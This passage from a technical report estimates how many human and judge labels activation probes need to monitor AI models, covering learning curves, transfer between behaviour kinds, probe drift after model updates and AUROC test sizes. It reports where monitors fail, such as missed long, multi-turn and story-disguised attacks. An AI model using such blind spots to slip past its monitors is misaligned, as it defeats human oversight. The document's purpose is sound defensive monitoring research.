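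For estimating a rate, the crossover is easy to calculate. If the judge's estimate is off by $B$ and the true rate is $p$, human labels alone are expected to do better once their number exceeds:

$$n = \frac{p(1-p)}{B^2}$$

The biased judge underestimates a 50% fabrication rate by 20 percentage points, so $n$ = 0.25 / 0.04, or about 6. Seven human labels would on average give a better estimate than a million labels from this judge. If the judge were off by only 2 points, it would take more than 625 human labels to do better. Training a probe takes many more trusted labels than estimating a rate, because the probe has to learn a direction among thousands of activations instead of a single number.

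Sun and colleagues' comparison can't settle the question for probes, because the quality and quantity of their labels changed together. McKenzie and colleagues got better results by training on both synthetic data and a few conversations from the target data sets than by training on either alone. But GPT-4o labelled both, so their result shows the benefit of more relevant text, not better labels. Some of the improvement may come from the probe learning more of GPT-4o's labelling habits on those data sets.

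Until someone runs the direct comparison, it makes sense to buy trusted labels for testing before buying any for training. With a budget of $1,000 and a behaviour that isn't rare, a developer could generate and judge 8,000 outputs for $128, at the earlier price of 1.6 cents each. The remaining $872 pays for about 580 human readings. About 200 of these could form the random test set, and another 256 could measure the judge's errors by length, topic and tone. If the errors look random, the developer can use the last 124 readings to check labels that differ from the probe's predictions. If the errors cluster on long answers, it is better to use those readings to check long answers that the judge marked as sound.

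## How many sampled examples a probe needs

The first sampled examples in a probe's training set usually improve the probe more than later ones, so at some point another label isn't worth its price. That point comes much sooner for some behaviours than for others. Published counts of the examples needed should be read carefully, because many come from existing data sets instead of a monitored model's own outputs.

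### The share of the gap that new examples close

Suppose a probe trained on cheap examples has an AUROC of $A_0$ on the outputs it will monitor, and a probe trained on plenty of those outputs would reach $A_*$. The difference is the transfer gap, whether it comes from domain, authorship or instruction. If adding $n$ labelled examples from the monitored source raises the AUROC to $A_n$, the share of the gap they close is:

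$$s(n) = \frac{A_n - A_0}{A_* - A_0}$$

For example, suppose a probe starts at 0.80 and could reach 0.95. If 50 new examples raise it to 0.89, they close 60% of the gap (0.09 of 0.15).

McKenzie and colleagues tested how much a few new examples improve their high-stakes probe. They took the probe trained on about 8,000 synthetic messages and trained it for 20 more passes on a small number of conversations, half of them high-stakes, that they had set aside for development from four outside data sets. In their summary of the work, they report that 32 conversations raised the mean AUROC from 0.91 to 0.94, and that 256 raised it above 0.97. With 256 conversations, the probe outperformed every classifier they had compared it with, including Llama-3.3-70B prompted to judge the conversations.

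Calculating the share also requires the ceiling, $A_*$. Checkervarty trained and tested probes on the same four sources and reached 0.981, though with a different model, Gemma-3-27B. If $A_*$ is 0.981, 32 conversations closed 42% of the gap and 256 closed about 85%.

The starting value of 0.91 is less certain, because it is also the probe's mean over all six outside data sets, two of which had no development conversations. If the probe started at 0.93 on the other four, the first 32 conversations closed only 20% of the gap, but 256 still closed 78%, so the figure for 256 is safer for planning.

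Training on the synthetic messages first helped throughout, though the advantage shrank as the number of real conversations grew. With 256 real conversations, a probe trained this way still beat one trained on the real conversations alone. A linear probe on this model has 8,192 weights and only a few hundred examples to fit them, so it helps to start from weights that are already roughly right.

A new probe trained on both kinds of data at once, with five copies of each real conversation, did slightly worse than the one trained on the real conversations last. The copies of the 256 real conversations made up only 1,280 of more than 9,000 examples, so the synthetic messages probably still dominated the training.

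Half of the added conversations were positives, which are expensive to collect when the behaviour is rare. At a prevalence of 0.5% and the earlier cost of $1,165 per 100 verified positives, the 16 positives in a set of 32 would cost about $190, and the 128 positives in a set of 256 would cost about $1,490.

### Learning curves for three monitoring targets

Checkervarty's study, published this year, shows how much the number of sampled examples a probe needs depends on what it monitors. He trained probes for three targets: whether a situation is high-stakes, whether a reply could harm a person, and whether a reply does what the user asked (instruction following, which is unrelated to instructed outputs). He tested them on 14 data sets with 6,462 conversations in total, using four data sets for each of the first two targets and six for instruction following.

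Four language models wrote the training conversations. Each worked from two prompts, a general one that only defined the target and a detailed one that also described the kinds of conversation in the test sets. Checkervarty trained probes on between 10 and 590 of these conversations, usually eight times at each size with a different random selection, and fitted a curve to the results for each test set:

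$$A(n) = L + \frac{U - L}{1 + (n/m)^{-k}}$$

Here $L$ is the AUROC where the curve starts, $U$ is the AUROC it approaches, and $k$ sets how steeply it rises. The half-gain size is $m$, because when $n = m$ the denominator is 2 and the probe has made half of its eventual improvement. The median half-gain size was 22 conversations for high stakes, 22 for harmful replies and 164 for instruction following.

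A probe needs several times its half-gain size, $m$, to come close to its final level. According to the formula, reaching 90% of the improvement takes $9^{1/k}$ times $m$. If $m$ is 22, that is about 200 conversations when $k$ is 1 and 66 when $k$ is 2. If $m$ is 164, it is about 1,480 when $k$ is 1 and 490 when $k$ is 2.

Checkervarty also trained probes on existing conversations from the same sources as the test sets. The first two columns of results below are averages over the four generating models, using the detailed prompt.

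| Target | 80 generated | 590 generated | 80 existing | Most existing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High stakes | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.96 (590 conversations) |
| Harmful reply | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.93 | 0.95 (170 conversations) |
| Instruction following | 0.71 | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.97 (300 conversations) |

For high stakes, 80 generated conversations worked as well as 80 existing ones, and existing conversations did better only in larger amounts. For instruction following, 110 existing conversations gave an AUROC of 0.88, higher than 590 generated ones gave on average. Even with the best of the four generating models, it took 590 conversations to reach 0.93, compared with 170 existing ones. A developer can therefore justify paying several times as much for a real example of instruction following as for a generated one.

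The number of examples required depended more on the target and test set than on anything the developer controls. The test set explained 42–45% of the variance in the logarithm of the half-gain size, mostly because this size differed between test sets for different targets. The generating model, the probed model and the prompt together explained less than 10%. Within instruction following, however, the generating model mattered about as much as the test set.

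Individual half-gain sizes are rough estimates. For a third of the curves that rose at all, the 95% interval for $m$ spans more than a factor of ten. Checkervarty also left out 68 curves on which the probe hardly improved, 49 of them from generated instruction-following data from which the probe learned nothing, so the median of 164 describes only cases where training worked.

The training counts also leave out some labelled data. To avoid overfitting, Checkervarty stopped training when the probe no longer improved on a separate development set from the same sources as the test sets. The development sets contained 1,908 conversations for high stakes, 290 for harmful replies and 404 for instruction following. A developer with 80 generated examples and no labelled conversations from the monitored source would need another way to decide when to stop training, and might get a worse probe.

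### How fast a probe learns and where it stops

A small half-gain size is no guarantee of a good probe, because a probe can learn quickly and then stop at a low AUROC. Checkervarty's comparison of conversations of the same kind as the test set shows this most clearly:

| Target | Half-gain size, generated | Final level, generated | Half-gain size, existing | Final level, existing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
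| High stakes | 7 | 0.95 | 12 | 0.99 |
| Harmful reply | 7 | 0.96 | 9 | 1.00 |
| Instruction following | 11 | 0.84 | 17 | 1.00 |

Probes trained on generated conversations improved at least as quickly as those trained on existing ones, but levelled off at lower scores. These final scores come from fitted curves, so some are extrapolations. Still, a developer whose instruction-following probe has levelled off near 0.84 would gain little from generating another thousand conversations of the same kind.

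More data can make a probe worse. With the general prompt, a probe trained on Llama-3.3-70B's instruction-following conversations had an AUROC of 0.78 with 80 examples and 0.71 with 590. A likely reason is that a larger set lets the probe learn features of Llama's writing that don't apply to other conversations.

Changing the generating prompt did raise the final level. For three of the four generating models, the detailed prompt improved the instruction-following probes by 0.14 to 0.18 over the general one at 590 conversations. For six test sets, Checkervarty also had Claude Opus 5 write five prompts based on the test conversations. On one test set, the best of these prompts beat the worst by 0.23 AUROC, while the half-gain size varied by less than a factor of 1.2 among prompts that kept to the original kind of conversation. A developer couldn't expect quite the same benefit, because Claude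 had read the conversations that Checkervarty then used to test the probes.

He also tried an adversarial method, in which one language model writes conversations meant to fool the probe and another labels them. After ten rounds, the version that included a description of the test sets raised the AUROC for instruction-following by 0.12, but raised it for harmful replies by less than 0.01. No run ended with a higher AUROC than a probe trained on the best ordinary generated set for the same target, so the adversarial method mainly helped probes that had started with poor data.

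The best generating model also depended on the number of conversations. For instruction following, Llama-3.3-70B led DeepSeek-V4-Pro by 0.08 with 80 conversations, but DeepSeek led by 0.05 with 590. A developer who compares generators on a small trial set could pick the wrong one for a larger set.

### When one kind of conversation covers another

The own-kind half-gain sizes in the second table are similar for all three targets, even though the overall medians are 22, 22 and 164. A probe for instruction following needs more data mainly because the target covers several different failures, and learning to spot one doesn't help much with the others. In Checkervarty's test sets, a reply might refuse a harmless question, rely on a stereotype, contradict a document that the user supplied, exaggerate what a text says, or repeat the answer to an earlier question.

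A probe trained only on the existing conversations about needless refusals scored 0.56 on the other kinds of conversation, barely better than guessing. It had presumably learned to recognise refusals, which doesn't help it detect when the assistant answers a question from the wrong document.

Checkervarty calls this property coverage and measures it in two ways. The transfer AUROC, $T$, comes from training a probe on one kind of conversation and testing it on the others. The multiplier, $R$, is the half-gain size of a mixed training set divided by that of a set containing only the test set's kind. If a mixed set has $K$ kinds in equal numbers and training on one kind doesn't help the probe on the others, only one example in $K$ is useful for any given kind, so $R$ is $K$. If the kinds are interchangeable, $R$ is 1.

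Measuring $R$ requires full learning curves, but a developer can calculate $T$ from a generated set once each conversation has a label for its kind. Checkervarty therefore proposes estimating the multiplier with a straight line between the two extremes, from 1 at $T = 1$ to $K$ at $T = 0.5$:

$$R = 1 + 2(K-1)(1-T)$$

For high stakes, with four kinds and a transfer AUROC of 0.98, this gives:

$$R = 1 + 2 \times 3 \times 0.02 = 1.12$$

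For instruction following, with six kinds and a transfer AUROC of 0.80, it gives:

$$R = 1 + 2 \times 5 \times 0.20 = 3.0$$

Multiplying by the own-kind half-gain sizes, 7 for high stakes and 11 for instruction following, gives predictions of 8 and 33 mixed conversations. The measured medians for the same generated sets were 8 and 117. The rule was therefore accurate for high stakes, the easy target, but predicted less than a third of the conversations needed for instruction following, the hard one.

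Checkervarty describes the rule as accurate to within a factor of two or three. On existing data, it came within a factor of two for 12 of the 14 test sets. On generated data, it did so for 8 of 13 and underestimated the other five. In the worst case, which involved assistants repeating an earlier answer, the rule predicted a multiplier of 3.1, but the measured multiplier was 32.

The rule may give underestimates partly because generated conversations resemble each other too closely. For instruction following, the transfer AUROC was 0.80 between generated kinds of conversation but only 0.59 between existing kinds. For the existing kinds, the rule gave a multiplier of 5.1, and the measured multiplier was 4.7. A developer who can estimate $T$ only from generated text should treat the result as a minimum and allow for at least three times as many examples.

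Natarajan, Jain and colleagues found that matching a probe to each kind of deception helped more than using one probe for all kinds, which suggests that probes trained on one kind transfer poorly to others. If so, a deception probe would need examples of each kind it is meant to detect. For a developer monitoring five kinds of lie that each need 50 positive examples, 250 examples of the easiest kind to elicit would not be a good substitute.

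### Existing data is not the model's own output

McKenzie and colleagues' deployment samples and Checkervarty's "real" samples come largely from other people's existing data sets. The high-stakes conversations in both studies include medical transcripts, doctor-patient dialogues, chatbot conversations that Anthropic released, and a synthetic data set of tool calls. The Llama model and the Gemma models in these experiments did not produce the conversations, so under this report's definitions the conversations are written examples.

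This matters little for high-stakes situations, where the monitor's input is mostly users' text, but it matters more for instruction following. In one of Checkervarty's test sets, the bad reply is a paraphrase of the assistant's previous answer, and in another it is a templated refusal. Both resemble failures a deployed model might produce, but a model that loses track of a conversation could fail in more varied ways.

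These learning curves therefore measure how many examples a probe needs to adapt to a new topic and format. They provide much less evidence about how many it needs to adapt to the monitored model's own writing. The researchers could select or construct positive examples of the behaviours tested, and these made up half of every training set. None of the curves concerns unprompted lying.

Obeso and colleagues' fabrication data comes closer, because the monitored models wrote the answers. They chose to label 2,000 long answers for each of their three secondary models, which doesn't show that a probe needs that many. The number is also hard to compare with Checkervarty's counts, because each answer can provide many labels. If an answer contains a total of 20 names, dates and citations, 2,000 answers provide 40,000 labels, although labels from the same answer are less informative than labels from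 different ones.

Fabrication probes transfer well between models, so a developer could collect fewer sampled examples by starting with published answers and adding some from the monitored model. Short trivia answers are a poorer substitute. The share of the gap they closed levelled off well below 100%, much as it did for Checkervarty's generated conversations.

### What the Gemini probes trained on

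The cyber-attack probes of Kramár and colleagues are also applied to users' prompts, so authorship isn't an issue for them either. The results still help show which kinds of example to collect, because the researchers tested the probes on several kinds they had deliberately left out of training.

The training mixture had five parts: ordinary short prompts, short attack requests, harmless security questions that resemble attacks, multi-turn conversations that became malicious, and multi-turn conversations that stayed harmless. Security experts selected and labelled the short attack requests and the harmless security questions. The researchers left out very long prompts, published jailbreaks (tricks for getting around a model's safeguards), and attacks that Gemini had disguised as stories.

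| Probe | Missed long attacks | Missed multi-turn attacks | Missed disguised attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention probe | 88% | 36% | 43% |
| Attention probe, long prompts added to training | 1% | 29% | 36% |
| New design, no long prompts in training | 3% | 26% | 42% |

Adding long prompts to the training data almost eliminated missed attacks in long prompts, but it made training 22 times as expensive, because activations for prompts of up to a million tokens don't fit in the processors' memory. A new probe design achieved nearly the same result without any long prompts in its training data. It averages scores within windows of ten tokens and takes the highest average, so the rest of a long document doesn't dilute the score of a short attack.

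The misses on multi-turn attacks were harder to fix. The probes in the table still missed between 26% and 36% of these attacks, even though the mixture included them. As in all of the study's test sets, the test conversations differed from the training ones, so including a kind of conversation in the mixture doesn't mean that the training set covers it well. The threshold was also part of the problem, because the researchers chose it by counting false alarms on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as missed attacks.

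Kramár and colleagues conclude that a probe needs both a suitable design and varied training data to work across all these conditions. But in Checkervarty's measurements, variety helped most when training on one kind of example didn't make the probe work on the others.

### After a model update

A developer may have to repeat some of this work whenever the monitored model changes, because its activations also change. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (Duan, 2026) tested how often updates make a probe unreliable. Duan trained linear probes on two small open models, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B, to detect harmful requests, high-stakes situations, private information, and prompts that a model should refuse. He then updated the models in up to 12 ways and ran the unchanged probes on the updated versions, for 2,520 combinations of model, target, update, layer and training sample.

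Quantization, which stores a model's weights with less precision so that it takes fewer computing resources to run, lowered AUROC by 0.05 or more in only 1.9% of those combinations. Fine-tuning with LoRA adapters caused a drop that large in about 43% of combinations, and fine-tuning a quantized model did so in 54%. Across all updates, probes for private information had such a drop 57% of the time, compared with 8% for probes that detect prompts a model should refuse.

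Duan tried repairs in order of cost:

1. Keep the probe unchanged.
2. Realign the new activations with the old ones, without labels.
3. Recalibrate the probe's scores.
4. Train a new classifier on a few labelled examples.
5. Retrain the probe on the full labelled set.

To realign the probe, the developer runs the same unlabelled texts through the old and new versions of the model and fits a map from the new activations to the old ones. The developer then applies the original probe to the converted activations. This can work because fine-tuning often changes how the activations encode the information a probe uses without destroying that information.

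Of 216 combinations, 105 needed no repair, and realignment was enough for the other 111. A repair could mean recovering only half of the lost AUROC, but the typical recovery was much better. Probes for private information had lost 0.13 to 0.15 AUROC, and realignment brought them back to between 0.853 and 0.861, from 0.855 before the update. In these tests, the probes therefore needed no more labelled training examples after an update.

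Probes that monitor replies may be harder to maintain than probes on the prompt. Duan's main tests used the last token of the prompt, but in a smaller check with 12 combinations, probes on the reply lost 0.08 AUROC, compared with 0.03 for probes on the prompt. Realignment also adds no information about behaviour that the old version of the model never showed. If fine-tuning leads a model to invent legal citations where it used to invent dates, the developer needs examples of the new fabrications.

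Even full retraining doesn't always require new labels. A developer who has kept the labelled texts can run them through the updated model, record the new activations and train again. Probes that Duan retrained on the updated models' activations recovered a median of 98% of the lost performance. The stored texts were written by the earlier version of the model, but that hardly matters for fabrication labels, because whether a citation exists doesn't depend on which version wrote it. Labels for lies are more likely to become wrong, because they depend on what the model knows, which an update can change.

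Duan's updates all kept the same architecture, so his results don't show whether realignment would carry a probe over to a new generation of models with a different design. The developer would probably have to retrain the probe, but could still use the stored texts whose labels remain valid.

### Testing can take more positives than training

To find out whether an update has cost a probe 0.05 AUROC, a developer needs a test set large enough to measure a difference that small. The usual approximation for the standard error of an AUROC is the Hanley–McNeil formula. For an AUROC of $A$ measured on $n_1$ positives and $n_0$ negatives, it is:

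$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{A(1-A) + (n_1 - 1)(Q_1 - A^2) + (n_0 - 1)(Q_2 - A^2)}{n_1 n_0}}$$

$$Q_1 = \frac{A}{2-A}, \qquad Q_2 = \frac{2A^2}{1+A}$$

$Q_1$ is the chance that two random positives both score above the same negative, and $Q_2$ is the chance that one positive scores above two random negatives. They are needed because pairs that share an example aren't independent. At an AUROC of 0.9, $Q_1$ is 0.818 and $Q_2$ is 0.853. With 1,000 negatives, the results are:

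| Positives in the test | Standard error | 95% interval | Cost of the positives at 0.5% prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.038 | 0.83 to 0.97 | $350 |
| 100 | 0.021 | 0.86 to 0.94 | $1,165 |
| 300 | 0.012 | 0.88 to 0.92 | $3,500 |

With 30 positives, a developer can't tell a mediocre probe from an excellent one. Adding negatives barely helps, since even 10,000 of them would leave the standard error at 0.038. By comparison, the 32 conversations that improved McKenzie and colleagues' probe contained 16 positives, and a set of 80 in Checkervarty's study contained 40. A developer might therefore need several times as many positives to measure a probe as to train it. The costs in the table assume that a judge finds the positives and a person checks them, so the test would leave out any positives the judge missed.

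Comparing two probes takes fewer positives if both score the same outputs, because an unusually hard set of positives lowers both AUROCs. If the two AUROC estimates have a correlation of 0.8, the standard error of their difference is $\sqrt{2(1-0.8)} = 0.63$ times that of a single estimate, or 0.024 with 30 positives and 0.008 with 300. An improvement of 0.03, like the one McKenzie and colleagues got from their first 32 conversations, would be easy to confirm with 300 positives but could be chance with 30.

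A test that covers several kinds of the behaviour needs enough positives of each. Otherwise the average AUROC could look excellent while the probe failed on one kind, as happened with the unprompted lies in Hollinsworth and colleagues' test. With 50 positives for each of six kinds, the standard error would be about 0.012 for the average AUROC and about 0.03 for the AUROC on each kind. The developer would see a complete failure on one kind, but could easily miss a drop of 0.05.

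The share of positives that a probe catches at a fixed threshold is even harder to measure. If the true share is 43%, the standard error of the estimate is 9 percentage points with 30 positives and 3 points with 300. The number of negatives also matters at this stage, because the developer uses them to set the threshold. With 1,000 negatives, a threshold that flags 0.1% of them depends on a single output, so it is better to have 10,000 or more. When a behaviour is rare, nearly every unflagged output is a negative and takes almost no effort to label. These outputs may include a few missed positives, probably with high scores, but only about ten in 10,000 will be above the threshold, so a person can read them all.
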